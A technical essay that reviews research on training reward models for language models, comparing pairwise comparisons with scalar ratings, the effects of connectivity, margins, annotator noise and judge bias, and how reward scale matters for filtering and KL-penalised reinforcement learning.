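Most of the gain comes from adding a tie option, and it appears almost entirely on RewardBench. The theorem is about new data from the training distribution, where the differences are no larger than the variation between runs. The results therefore support using finer grades in practice, but hardly test the theory behind them.

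Ties are useful even when they replace decisive comparisons. In another experiment, the number of training pairs stayed at 32,768 while the share of ties rose from zero to 75%. RewardBench accuracy changed by less than two percentage points for both models. The predicted probabilities improved much more. Gemma's cross-entropy loss against the large model's probabilities fell from 6.5 to about 0.6. Training on ties alone failed. A model can fit ties perfectly by giving every response the same reward.

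### Which responses to compare

The simulation in which pairwise regression failed had no comparisons across the coordinate that mattered. Pukdee and colleagues define a quantity, connectivity, that captures this problem for any class of reward models $\mathcal H$. For two reward functions $f$ and $g$, let $\Delta f$ and $\Delta g$ be the gaps that they assign to a pair. Then

$$\lambda=\inf_{f,g\in\mathcal H}\frac{\mathbb E_{\text{training pairs}}\big[(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{test}}(f-g)},$$

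where the variance is taken within each prompt. Connectivity is low if two reward functions can nearly agree on every compared pair and still disagree about the responses that the developer cares about.

Suppose a prompt has four responses and raters compare only A with B and C with D. Adding the same constant to the rewards of A and B doesn't change the reward gap in either training comparison, so $\lambda=0$. If one comparison in a hundred is between B and C, $\lambda$ is at most 0.04. If raters compare all six pairs equally often, $\lambda$ is 2.67. For ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking with one score per item, connectivity corresponds to the Fiedler value of the comparison graph, which is zero when the graph is disconnected. For a linear reward model, it is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix.

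This problem is less severe with ratings. If raters score all four responses on one scale, the developer can order A and C even though nobody compared them. That is why pointwise regression did so well in the first row of the simulation, and it is a reason to favour ratings when comparisons cover few of the possible pairs.

Connectivity limits the error in the learned gaps, but a given error does more damage when the true gaps, or margins, are small. For a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on $n$ pairs, Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

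$$\text{accuracy}\ \ge\ \sup_{k>0}\left[\Pr\big(|\text{true gap}|\ge k\big)-\frac{D\cdot C_n}{k^2\lambda}\right],$$

where $D$ is a constant, $C_n$ measures the complexity of the model class at that sample size, and the class must contain the true reward. In their simulations, they varied how strongly the rejected responses concentrated on bad or good ones. Both extremes reduced connectivity, and low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy. High connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy, because $\lambda$ describes the worst pair of reward functions and the true reward may be easier to learn.

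They also measured both quantities for the four preference data sets whose accuracies on UltraFeedback pairs differed by up to eight percentage points. UltraFeedback had the largest average margin and the second-highest connectivity, and ranked first in accuracy. SHP, a data set of Reddit comments, had the highest connectivity but the smallest margin, and ranked second. The two safety-focused sets had decent margins but low connectivity, and ranked last. This agrees with the theory, but it is a weak test because there are two explanatory quantities and only four data sets. Also, the less connected of the two safety sets was slightly more accurate than the other.

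Developers influence both quantities when they pair the best of $N$ responses with another from the same batch. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, analyse what a Bradley-Terry model learns from such pairs. In the simplest version, the rejected response is a fresh draw from the same language model. If there are many possible responses, the learned reward is then approximately

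$$(N-1)\log F(x,y)$$

plus a constant for each prompt, where $F(x,y)$ is the share of the model's responses that are no better than $y$.

This reward ranks responses correctly, but the size of the gaps between them depends on how the developer built the pairs. The gap between responses at the 90th and 50th percentiles is 0.6 for $N=2$ and 8.8 for $N=16$. The gap between the 99th and 90th percentiles is only 1.4 for $N=16$. These values reflect where responses rank among the samples, and would be the same whether the best response was brilliant or merely adequate.

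Larger $N$ widens the margins but lowers connectivity, because nearly all comparisons then involve a top response. In theory, a large $N$ is therefore better when labels are scarce and a small $N$ is better when they are plentiful. In simulations, $N=2$ matched or beat larger values with 8,192 or more pairs, and with 131,072 pairs it was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than $N=8$. On UltraFeedback prompts, 2,048 pairs with $N=16$ gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with $N=2$, and, unlike in the simulations, larger $N$ never became worse.

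That is a fourfold saving in labels only if each pair counts as one label, however many comparisons it takes to find. Pukdee and colleagues write that a tournament finds the best of $N$ responses in at most $\log_2N$ comparisons, rounded up, but that is the number of rounds. A tournament among 16 responses has 15 matches, so 2,048 pairs would take 30,720 comparisons, almost four times the 8,192 pairs otherwise needed. The other 14 comparisons from each tournament could also go into the training data. A large $N$ saves labels only if raters can pick out the best of 16 responses at a glance, which seems more plausible for images than for long answers.

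How the rejected response is made also affects whether the Bradley-Terry model fits. Pukdee and colleagues show that the model fits exactly if the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently given the prompt. Making the rejected response by editing the chosen one can break this condition. In a simulation that broke it, training still recovered the intended reward. However, with 131,072 comparisons, the predicted preference probabilities were off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 when the condition held.

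### Are raters less noisy when they compare?

A comparison can beat a rating difference only if raters judge the gap between two responses more accurately side by side than by scoring each response alone. When the gap is small, the variance of their side-by-side error must be less than $2/\pi$ (about 64%) of the variance of the error in a rating difference.

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues ran experiments with human raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Comparisons had less noise per judgement than scores on a variety of tasks and were usually faster to collect, which directly supports the usual claim that people compare better than they score. But each comparison carried less information, so their theory favours comparisons only when the difference in noise is large enough. The advantage may be smaller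 for long chatbot answers, because the rater has to keep two of them in mind.

*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) compared the formats directly, using language models as judges. Two Gemini models judged 2,046 text descriptions of how a simulated lunar lander behaved from some moment on. They scored each description from 0 to 10, compared descriptions in pairs, and ranked whole groups. The simulator's own reward determined the correct order. Scoring ordered 57.1% of pairs correctly for the weaker judge and 55.3% for the stronger one, with ties counted as half correct. Direct comparison reached 65.2% and 66.0%, and ranking reached 64.3% and 65.7%.

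Much of this gap comes from ties. The weaker judge gave equal scores in 47% of pairs and the stronger one in 50%. On the remaining pairs, their accuracy was about 63% and 61% respectively, not far below direct comparison, though the tied pairs may have been harder, so this isn't a like-for-like comparison. The stronger judge gave 731 of the descriptions a score of 9, so a finer scale or an average of several scores might recover part of the difference. Ties don't explain the whole gap, however, since comparison had its largest advantage, 10 to 15 points, on pairs with clearly different outcomes, where a good scorer shouldn't produce ties.

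Accuracy was also modest in every format partly because it was measured against the simulator's scores. Both judges ranked pairs perfectly when one of the two landers had crashed. When one had come to rest and the other had run out of time, they agreed with the simulator only 62% to 66% of the time. In most of those timeouts, the lander was already standing still but received no bonus because its engines were still firing slightly. The judges' instructions didn't mention this condition.

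The kind of labelling error matters as well as the amount. Yu trained lander controllers on simulated comparisons in which about 25% of the labels were wrong. The average return fell from 262 to 70 when the errors were spread evenly over all pairs, but only to 258 when they were concentrated on near-ties and to 250 when they came from a preference for whichever option came first. A second version of the method, which also learned to predict comparisons from the lander's state, reached about 260 in every case. These controllers learned directly from comparisons, without a reward model, so the numbers don't apply to reward models. The pattern matches the milder effect of Bradley-Terry flips on a minimum-norm fit, and a preference for the first option averages out if the order is random.

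Other biases don't average out, and side-by-side judging may make them worse. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) gave the lower-quality responses superficial features that a language model judge tends to favour. Pairwise preferences flipped in about 35% of cases, compared with about 9% for absolute scores. Part of the scores' stability may come from the same coarseness that produced so many ties in the lander experiment, because a small bias rarely moves a response from one grade to the next. Even so, a judge that has to choose between two similar answers may well decide based on formatting or tone.

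The lower noise of comparisons may matter more than such biases to a developer who can collect only a few thousand judgements, but the 35% should matter more to one who generates millions of labels with a language model.

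## Experiments on matched data

A fair test of labels would keep the prompts, responses, raters and base model (the pretrained language model that becomes the reward model) the same, and change only whether raters score responses or compare them. Public data sets rarely allow this. HH-RLHF, a data set from Anthropic, has comparisons for over 160,000 pairs of responses but no ratings. UltraFeedback has GPT-4's ratings of four responses to each of 64,000 prompts, and developers turn these into comparisons by keeping only which response was rated higher. A developer who trains one model on each data set changes the prompts, responses and raters as well as the type of label.

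These other differences can outweigh the effect of label format. Wang and colleagues cite results on Chat-Hard, the part of RewardBench that pairs great responses with merely good ones. Llama-3-70B scored no more than 60% there after training on either HH-RLHF's comparisons or HelpSteer's human ratings, but above 80% after training on HelpSteer2. HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 contain ratings of the same five attributes on the same scale, so label format can't explain the gap between them. Label quality may explain it, because HelpSteer had one annotator for each response and HelpSteer2 had three to five.

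The base model also affects scores. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of Llama-3.1-8B on the same ratings with the same loss. RewardBench scores ranged from 72.9 for the plain pretrained model to 84.2 for a version already fine-tuned on example answers. Leaderboards are therefore of little help in choosing between pairwise and scalar labels. Ahrabian and colleagues note that models trained on ratings had topped RewardBench several times, but that about half of the top 30 entries in December 2024 used a Llama 3 base model.

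### Rating and comparing the same responses

HelpSteer2-Preference comes closest to the fair test. Annotators saw a prompt with two responses and rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then said which response was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. Three to five annotators worked independently on each task.

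Wang and colleagues combined the annotators' answers by averaging the three most similar preferences on each task and rounding to the nearest whole number. They dropped the 10% of tasks on which those three differed by more than two points, and the 22% on which the rounded average was zero. This left 6,766 pairs for training and 352 for validation.

They measured agreement between annotators with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily:

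$$\kappa = 1-\frac{\text{mean squared disagreement between annotators}}{\text{mean squared disagreement expected by chance}} .$$

The raw preferences had a kappa of 0.489. Keeping the three most similar answers and dropping the tasks with a wide spread raised it to 0.843, and dropping the zeros raised it further to 0.878. The helpfulness ratings had a kappa of 0.791. These figures don't show that people agree more when they compare than when they rate, because the first step selects answers that agree. Dropping the zeros also removes the middle of the scale, which increases the disagreement expected by chance and so raises kappa even if annotators disagree as much as before. The kappa of 0.878 applies only to the cleaned training labels, and what a developer gets from raters is closer to 0.489.

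Comparisons and ratings mostly contained the same information, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings. Some agreement is to be expected, because each annotator had just rated both responses and would probably not contradict those ratings. The experiment therefore can't show how people compare responses they haven't already rated.

The main evidence that comparisons add information is that annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of equally rated pairs. The two responses had equal helpfulness ratings in about 27% of tasks, so comparisons broke the tie in about 12% of all tasks. In another 7.4%, the ratings differed but the comparisons were tied. Overall, comparisons ranked one response above the other in 78% of tasks, and ratings did so in 73%.

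Even the 45.5% could be partly an artefact of how the answers were combined. The annotators could not call a tie. Suppose those who saw no difference between two responses tossed a coin and rated one or the other "slightly better". The procedure averages the three most similar answers, and the average rounds to zero unless all three agree. They would agree 25% of the time with three annotators, 62.5% of the time with four, and always with five. Pure guessing could therefore produce a figure near 45.5% if most tasks had three or four annotators.

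Some of the remaining agreement may come from the instructions, which told annotators to prefer the shorter response when two seemed otherwise tied. Annotators who follow this rule can agree without noticing any finer difference in quality. The models trained on the comparisons are better evidence than annotator agreement of whether the comparisons contain useful extra information.

### Scores with a 70-billion-parameter model

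All the reward models started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The regression models used the squared loss on ratings. For comparisons, Wang and colleagues tried three versions of the Bradley-Terry loss. The plain version uses only which response won. The margin version, from Llama 2, subtracts the strength of preference $m$ (1, 2 or 3) from the reward gap. The weighted version, which was new, multiplies each pair's loss by $m$:

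$$L_{\text{weighted}} = -m\,\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big).$$

This has the same effect as including a strong preference three times in the training data. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, whose overall score is the average of four categories.

| Training | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, five attributes | 92.4 | 95.0 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
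| Regression, helpfulness only | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Bradley-Terry, plain | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Bradley-Terry, margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Bradley-Terry, weighted | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Plain, started from helpfulness regression | 92.7 | 98.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 |
| Margin, started from helpfulness regression | 93.0 | 98.3 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
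| Weighted, started from helpfulness regression | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

Wang and colleagues compare the best model of each kind, which score 93.0 on RewardBench for ratings and 92.7 for comparisons. They conclude that the format of the labels doesn't matter much as long as training uses all the information in them. The first part of that conclusion is fair, because with about 3,000 test pairs and an accuracy near 93%, sampling error alone has a standard deviation of about half a point, so a gap of 0.3 is weak evidence of a difference. The scores are also slightly inflated, because for each row they tried three learning rates, tested up to four checkpoints from each run on RewardBench and reported the highest score.

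The second half of the conclusion rests on the rise from 91.5 to 92.7 when the loss is weighted by strength of preference. The margin loss uses the same strengths but gained nothing overall, so having the information isn't enough. Wang and colleagues suggest that the margin can penalise predictions that are already right. If annotators said "much better" and the model predicts a gap of 1 in the correct direction, the margin loss is 2.13 and the weighted loss is 0.94. If the model predicts a gap of 3 in the wrong direction, the losses are 6.0 and 9.1. The weighted loss therefore penalises clear mistakes more than the margin loss does, and correct predictions less. It also gives less influence to slight preferences, which are probably mislabelled more often.

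In a linear model that fits every pair, this advantage would eventually disappear with more training. Once a pair's gap $g$ is large, its coefficient in the gradient is about $e^{-g}$ under the plain loss, $e^{-(g-\log m)}$ under the weighted loss and $e^{-(g-m)}$ under the margin loss. These differ only by a fixed shift in the gap, of at most 3, while the gaps grow without limit. All three losses therefore lead to the maximum-margin classifier and rank new pairs the same way. One pass over 6,766 pairs in batches of 128 takes only 53 updates, far too few to reach that classifier, so the gain of 1.2 points, if real, depends on stopping early.

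The data are also imperfectly matched. The ratings cover both responses to about 10,000 prompts, including the pairs that the comparison data leave out, and the regression models trained on them twice. That is about 310 updates if each rated response counts as one example. Training the Bradley-Terry models for more epochs would not have fixed this, since a second epoch raised their validation loss drastically and lowered their RewardBench scores. So the 1.5-point gap between plain Bradley-Terry and helpfulness regression could come from the label, the loss, the strength information or the amount of data.

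Wang and colleagues also used the same comparisons to train a Pairwise Justifier, which takes both responses as input together. It scored 90.0 when trained to predict only the winner and 88.1 when trained to write out the annotators' reasons first. The plain Bradley-Terry model scored 91.5, so processing the responses together gave no advantage here.

### What comparisons add to ratings

The best result came from using both kinds of label. A model trained first on helpfulness ratings and then on comparisons with the weighted loss scored 93.7 on RewardBench. Wang and colleagues then extrapolated the change in weights between the two stages, which raised the score to 94.1, the highest of more than 140 models on 1 October 2024. They chose how far to extrapolate by searching over dozens of values, so the extra 0.4 points are weak evidence of improvement.

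A control run repeated the second stage with pairs made from the ratings, to test whether real comparisons were needed. It scored 92.9, about the same as the starting model's 93.0. This is a much cleaner test than the main experiment because the loss, the starting model and the source of the responses are the same for both kinds of pairs. But the starting model had already trained on those ratings, so pairs made from them could hardly teach it anything new, while the real comparisons added new judgements by the annotators. A second, independent set of ratings might have helped just as much, but this was not tested.

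The 0.8-point difference between real comparisons and converted ratings is also smaller than the effect of cleaning the comparisons. Keeping the tasks with a wide spread of preferences lowered the score from 93.7 to 92.7, and also using every annotation instead of the three most similar lowered it to 92.3. Removing 42 prompts that shared a seven-word sequence with a RewardBench prompt lowered the score from 93.7 to 93.3.

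Wang and colleagues ran a further experiment that avoids the problem with the starting model. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. They trained once on the human comparisons and once on pairs made from the helpfulness ratings, with the same loss and the same search over settings. The table gives results on two tests of response quality, both judged by GPT-4 models, along with the language model's scores before DPO.

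| Training pairs | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 38.1 | 55.7 |
| From human comparisons | 40.4 | 52.8 |
| From helpfulness ratings | 32.6 | 47.7 |

Human comparisons did better on both tests. The AlpacaEval difference of 7.8 points is more than three times its standard error, so it probably isn't chance. Both data sets supply only the winner of each pair, so the experiment tests whether direct comparisons or rating differences give better binary labels. The result favours direct comparison, though part of the advantage could again come from the heavy filtering of the comparisons. The result isn't evidence against regression on ratings, because converting the ratings to pairs discarded the size of every difference.

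### The same labels with smaller models

Ahrabian and colleagues repeated the comparison with 40 chat models of between 0.5 and 10.3 billion parameters. They trained each model twice, once with regression on the HelpSteer2 ratings and once with plain Bradley-Terry on HelpSteer2-Preference. Regression scored higher for 37 of the 40 models, with an average of 75.6 against 62.6 for Bradley-Terry. In the earlier comparison, at 70 billion parameters, the scores were 92.4 and 91.5. The table gives a selection of the results.

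| Base model | Billions of parameters | Regression | Bradley-Terry | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 | 59.0 | 61.6 | −2.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.2 | 67.8 | 55.6 | 12.2 |
| Phi-3-small | 7.4 | 72.4 | 74.1 | −1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6 | 86.5 | 76.1 | 10.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0 | 83.2 | 68.7 | 14.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.2 | 88.1 | 72.3 | 15.8 |
| Falcon3-10B | 10.3 | 85.9 | 57.7 | 28.2 |

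In their results, the average gap is larger for the larger models. It is 5.3 points for the nine models with fewer than 2 billion parameters and 16.3 points for the 21 models with 6 billion or more. They nevertheless suggest that the gap is smaller for stronger models, which would explain why it nearly vanishes at 70 billion parameters. If the gap does close with size, it must do so somewhere above 10 billion.

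Regression had several advantages besides the form of the label. One was that the ratings gave five grades for each response, one per attribute, and so ten for each pair, while the comparisons gave only a winner. Ten grades on a five-point scale can hold up to 23 bits, but the real amount is much smaller because the attributes overlap. The extra attributes are unlikely to explain a gap of 13 points, since a 70-billion-parameter model trained on all five did slightly worse than one trained on helpfulness alone.

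The regression models also made some use of comparisons. A five-attribute model outputs five numbers, but RewardBench requires a single score, so Ahrabian and colleagues searched for the attribute weights that best ranked HelpSteer2-Preference's validation pairs. This could matter if, for instance, annotators prefer shorter responses and verbosity should have a negative weight. But the search sets only five numbers, and the same validation pairs were used to choose a checkpoint for the Bradley-Terry models.

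Training length was probably more important. The Bradley-Terry models trained for one epoch on 6,766 pairs in batches of 64, which is 106 updates. The regression models trained for two epochs on about 20,000 rated responses, or roughly 625 updates, and the highest learning rate they could use was nearly twice as large. The AdamW optimiser changes each weight by about the learning rate at each step, so the regression models' weights could move about ten times as far.

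The Bradley-Terry scores look more like the result of failed training than of a less informative label. On RewardBench's Chat category, which pairs good responses with bad ones and is the easiest, five of the Bradley-Terry models scored below 60%, where guessing would give 50%. The same five base models scored between 92.7% and 96.6% when trained with regression. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on these comparisons reached 97.5%, so the comparisons contain enough information to separate good chat responses from bad ones.

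Small models can also learn well from binary labels when they have more of them. Liu and colleagues trained small Llama and Gemma models on roughly 80,000 simulated binary labels, and the models scored 76.7% and 82.4% on RewardBench. Ahrabian and colleagues trained Llama and Gemma models of about the same sizes on about a twelfth as many pairs, and those models scored 55.6% and 69.9%. The comparison is rough because the two studies' pairs and labels came from different sources.

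Ahrabian and colleagues report that Bradley-Terry training was much less stable and overfitted more. For a developer with a small model and several thousand labelled pairs, regression on ratings therefore looks like the safer choice, but the result doesn't show that ratings are the better label. A stronger test would train the small models on rating differences and on comparisons for the same pairs, with the same number of updates. Starting Bradley-Terry training from a model already fitted to ratings would also help to show whether the poor results come from the starting point or the label. At 70 billion parameters, starting this way raised the plain Bradley-Terry score from 91.5 to 92.7.

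### Changing only the loss

Sun and colleagues held the labels fixed and changed the loss. They trained small reward models on fixed features from six language models, using prompts from two data sets. An existing reward model acted as the annotator and compared pairs of responses, with errors more likely when its two scores were close. The team completed more than 12,000 training runs, varying the number of labels, their error rate, the method of choosing pairs and the random seed. They measured success by how much the annotator's score improved when the trained model picked the best of 500 responses.

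One study compared the Bradley-Terry loss with its own method, which classifies single responses as winners or losers. Classification generally gave the larger improvement when both used the same type of neural network, at every amount of data from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but it lost more accuracy than the classifier as the error rate rose towards 38%.

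The two losses are more alike than their descriptions suggest. Let $a$ be the average reward of the two responses in a pair and $b$ half of the gap between them, so that the preferred response has reward $a+b$ and the rejected one $a-b$. The classifier's loss on the pair is

$$\log\!\big(1+e^{-(b+a)}\big)+\log\!\big(1+e^{-(b-a)}\big).$$

For any given gap, this is smallest when $a=0$. Classification therefore does what a pairwise loss does, widening the gap in the labelled direction, and also penalises pairs whose average reward is far from zero. With the squared loss and targets of +1 and −1, the split is exact:

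$$(a+b-1)^2+(a-b+1)^2 = 2(b-1)^2+2a^2 .$$

The first term is regression on the reward gap, with a target gap of 2. The second is a penalty much like the one Hong and colleagues added to the Bradley-Terry loss, which also discourages shifts between prompts. Such a penalty limits what the model can fit, which should help when many labels are wrong and could hurt when nearly all are right. This would match the results, though Sun and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

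Prompt offsets don't cause the problem here that they cause in regression on ratings. Each pair supplies one winner and one loser, so the labels for every prompt average to zero, however harsh the annotator is. A loss can treat each response separately and still benefit from the annotator's comparison, which has already subtracted the offset.

Some evidence also favours pairwise losses, since the Bradley-Terry loss beat regression in the work on mathematical reasoning that Lee and colleagues cite.

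### Comparing responses to different prompts

The choice of pairs had a clearer effect than the choice of loss. When Sun and colleagues let the simulated annotator compare responses to different prompts, the resulting reward models were better with all three learning methods. They attribute the improvement to fewer annotator mistakes, since such pairs usually differ more in quality.

If rewards are Gaussian and those of responses to the same prompt have variance 1, an annotator who follows the Bradley-Terry model labels 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly. If the prompts' average rewards also vary with variance 1, the reward gap between responses to different prompts has twice the variance of the same-prompt gap, and the annotator labels 72.5% of those pairs correctly.

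The experiments support this explanation. When Sun and colleagues paired the two middle responses out of ten, same-prompt comparisons often produced a useless reward model, and comparing across prompts made a large difference. When they paired the best response with the worst, comparing across prompts helped little but did no obvious harm. Randomly chosen pairs resembled the middle pairs, so developers who sample two responses at random may be wasting much of their raters' effort.

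But larger gaps in quality between responses aren't always better. The same paper proves that a Bradley-Terry neural network recovers the true reward gaps as data increase, but the bound on its error weakens when one response is almost certain to win. Sun and colleagues infer that raters should compare responses fairly close in quality.

The simulated annotator also has an advantage over people, because it scores all prompts on a single scale. A person may find it hard to say whether a good explanation of why the sky is blue is better than a mediocre poem. Comparing responses to different prompts also removes one of the main advantages of comparisons over ratings, because the rater's feelings about the prompts no longer cancel out.

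### Simulated ratings and comparisons in control tasks

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) changed the label and the loss together, but took both kinds of label from the same true reward. They used ten control tasks, such as making a simulated body walk or a car merge into traffic. For each task, they cut recordings of partly trained controllers into segments of up to 50 steps. They rated each segment from 1 to 10 by dividing the range of total rewards into ten equal bands. For comparisons, they recorded which of two segments had the higher total, leaving out nearly equal pairs. They trained the reward models with the squared loss on ratings and the Bradley-Terry loss on comparisons.

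Metz and colleagues then trained a new controller on each learned reward and measured its true performance. In every task, some other kind of feedback matched or beat comparisons, which the researchers see as a challenge to the usual preference for comparisons.

The study included four other kinds of feedback. In two of them, the simulated rater judged clusters of similar situations and actions, either scoring one cluster or comparing two. Both generally did better than scores or comparisons of individual segments, so what the rater judged seems to have mattered more than whether it scored or compared. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that cluster labels would be hard to collect in practice.

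These results are weak evidence about human raters, because the simulation leaves out the main reasons for preferring comparisons. All segments in a task are scored on one scale, so there are no prompt offsets to cancel. In the tests with noise, ratings and comparisons have errors of comparable size, whereas the case for comparisons depends on people making smaller errors when comparing than when rating. A ten-point rating also keeps most of the information in the true reward. Under these conditions, the theory predicts no advantage in ranking for comparisons, and the experiments found no general one. Metz and colleagues recommend measuring the noise in each kind of human feedback.

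Christiano and colleagues used a similar simulated rater in their 2017 work on learning from comparisons and flipped 10% of its labels at random. Metz and colleagues instead add noise to the underlying reward, so mistakes occur mainly between segments of similar quality. As the noise increased, the rewards learned from ratings and those learned from comparisons both became clearly less correlated with the true reward in the two walking and running tasks they show.

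### What ranking tests miss

RewardBench scores and the choice of the best of 500 responses depend only on the order of the rewards, so neither test measures value error. These experiments therefore don't test the theory's claim that values are harder to learn than signs. They also leave out an advantage of regression, which is that it predicts ratings on a meaningful scale.

Ranking tests have their own biases. The best model from Wang and colleagues scored 5.7 points lower on Chat-Hard than Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, the model closest to it on the leaderboard. The two were within 2.2 points of each other on the parts of Chat-Hard labelled by people, but 10.8 to 19.2 points apart on the parts labelled by GPT-4, perhaps because Skywork's training data included GPT-4's judgements. These larger gaps far exceed the 1.5-point difference between 70-billion-parameter models trained on ratings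 and those trained on plain comparisons.

A learned reward that closely tracks the true one may still not be good for training. Metz and colleagues found only a weak relationship between a learned reward's correlation with the true reward and the performance of the controller trained on it. With a simulated four-legged body, the correlation was high but the controller was well below expert level. With a simulated human body, some controllers came close to expert performance although the correlation was low. Multiplying every reward by ten changes neither correlation nor ranking accuracy, but it may affect a training algorithm that uses the rewards directly.

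## When the size of the reward matters

A reward model trained on comparisons can put its rewards on any scale and shift them by a different amount for each prompt. A minimum-norm fit to either pairwise or scalar labels can also shrink the rewards. How much harm these changes do depends on how the developer uses the rewards. The table shows which uses give a different result after three kinds of change. Uneven stretching means widening some gaps between rewards more than others while keeping the order of responses within each prompt. Drift means the language model's movement away from its starting point during reinforcement learning.

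| Use | Multiply all rewards by 10 | Add a constant for each prompt | Uneven stretching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the best of N responses | Same | Same | Same |
| Keeping the top responses across all prompts | Same | Different | Different |
| Keeping every response above a fixed score | Different | Different | Different |
| Reinforcement learning, fixed drift penalty | Different | Same | Different |
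| Reinforcement learning, fixed limit on drift | Same | Same | Different |
| Reinforcement learning, rewards divided by each group's spread | Almost the same | Same | Different |
| Adding a second reward, then picking the best response | Different | Same | Different |

### Picking and filtering

Best-of-N sampling depends only on how the reward model ranks the responses to each prompt. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model with perfect ranking accuracy is always optimal for best-of-N, however distorted its reward values are.

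Rejection sampling is similar, except that the developer then fine-tunes the language model on the selected responses. Lambert describes two ways to select them. Taking the best response to each prompt again needs only the order within prompts, but taking the highest rewards overall needs rewards that are comparable between prompts. In his example, five prompts have four responses each, and the best responses score 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The five highest-scoring responses overall include two to the third prompt and none to the fifth. Adding 0.6 to all four rewards for the fifth prompt would not change the Bradley-Terry loss on comparisons within prompts, but the overall selection would then consist of all four responses to that prompt and only one other.

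A fixed threshold also needs a known scale. The regression models that Wang and colleagues trained on HelpSteer2 typically gave scores between 0 and 4, the range of the ratings, where 3 means mostly helpful and 4 means perfectly helpful. A developer can therefore keep every response that scores above 3. Their best Bradley-Terry model gave rewards from −33.5 to 2.65 on RewardBench, although it had started as a regression model. A reward of −5 from this model means little without the rewards of other responses to the same prompt. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend regression models for filtering training data. They recommend Bradley-Terry models for reinforcement learning because those models were slightly more accurate.

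They also call the regression scores well calibrated, but staying within the right range doesn't guarantee this. Suppose ratings run from 0 to 4 and average 2, and a model's scores differ from that average by only a tenth as much as the true ratings do. A response worth 4 then gets a score of 2.2. Every score is within the range, yet a threshold of 3 rejects every response. To check calibration, a developer can group held-out responses by predicted score and compare each group's average rating with the prediction.

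Training on comparisons can push scores apart even when the model is restricted to a bounded scale. *Think Before You Score* reports that a Bradley-Terry-style objective steadily raised the scores of preferred images and lowered those of rejected images, because the objective always rewarded a wider gap. Its remedy is to stop rewarding the gap once it exceeds a set margin.

Comparisons can provide a threshold if one of the options is to reject the response. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) adds this outside option and defines the reward as the log-odds of choosing the response over rejecting it. A reward of 0 means the response is as likely to be chosen as rejected, and a reward of 2 means it has an 88% chance of being chosen. The labels are still binary, but they fix the zero point, which is undefined when responses are compared only with one another.

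### A penalty for drifting

In reinforcement learning, developers usually add a penalty for drift so that the language model keeps its existing abilities and doesn't exploit errors in the reward model. Write $\pi$ for the language model, $\pi_0$ for the starting model and $\mathrm{KL}$ for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Training then maximises

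$$\mathbb E_\pi[r]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the reward model halves all its rewards, this becomes

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_\pi[r]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\tfrac12\Big(\mathbb E_\pi[r]-2\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\Big).$$

The factor of one half in front doesn't affect which language model is best, so halving all rewards is equivalent to doubling the penalty.

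A language model free to choose any probabilities would maximise the objective with

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}.$$

Suppose two responses start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 1. With $\lambda=0.5$, the best language model is $e^2\approx7.4$ times as likely to produce the higher-reward response as the other, which is a probability of 88% if these are the only two responses. Halving the rewards lowers the ratio to 2.7 and the probability to 73%. Adding a constant to both rewards, such as a prompt offset, doesn't change the ratio, because it multiplies both terms of the ratio by the same factor.

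Uniform shrinkage is therefore easy to correct. A developer whose reward model keeps a tenth of every true gap can use a tenth of the penalty, and would normally find that value by trying several. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that a penalty is equivalent to a limit on drift. If the developer fixes the limit instead, the scale of the rewards does not affect the solution.

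No single penalty can correct a reward scale that varies between prompts. Suppose the better response's true reward is higher by 1 on each of two prompts, but the reward model gives gaps of 1 and 5. With a penalty of $\lambda=1$, training multiplies the odds of the better response by 2.7 on the first prompt and by 148 on the second. Bradley-Terry training could plausibly cause such variation, since Hong and colleagues found that the distance between hidden states grew much more for some pairs than for others.

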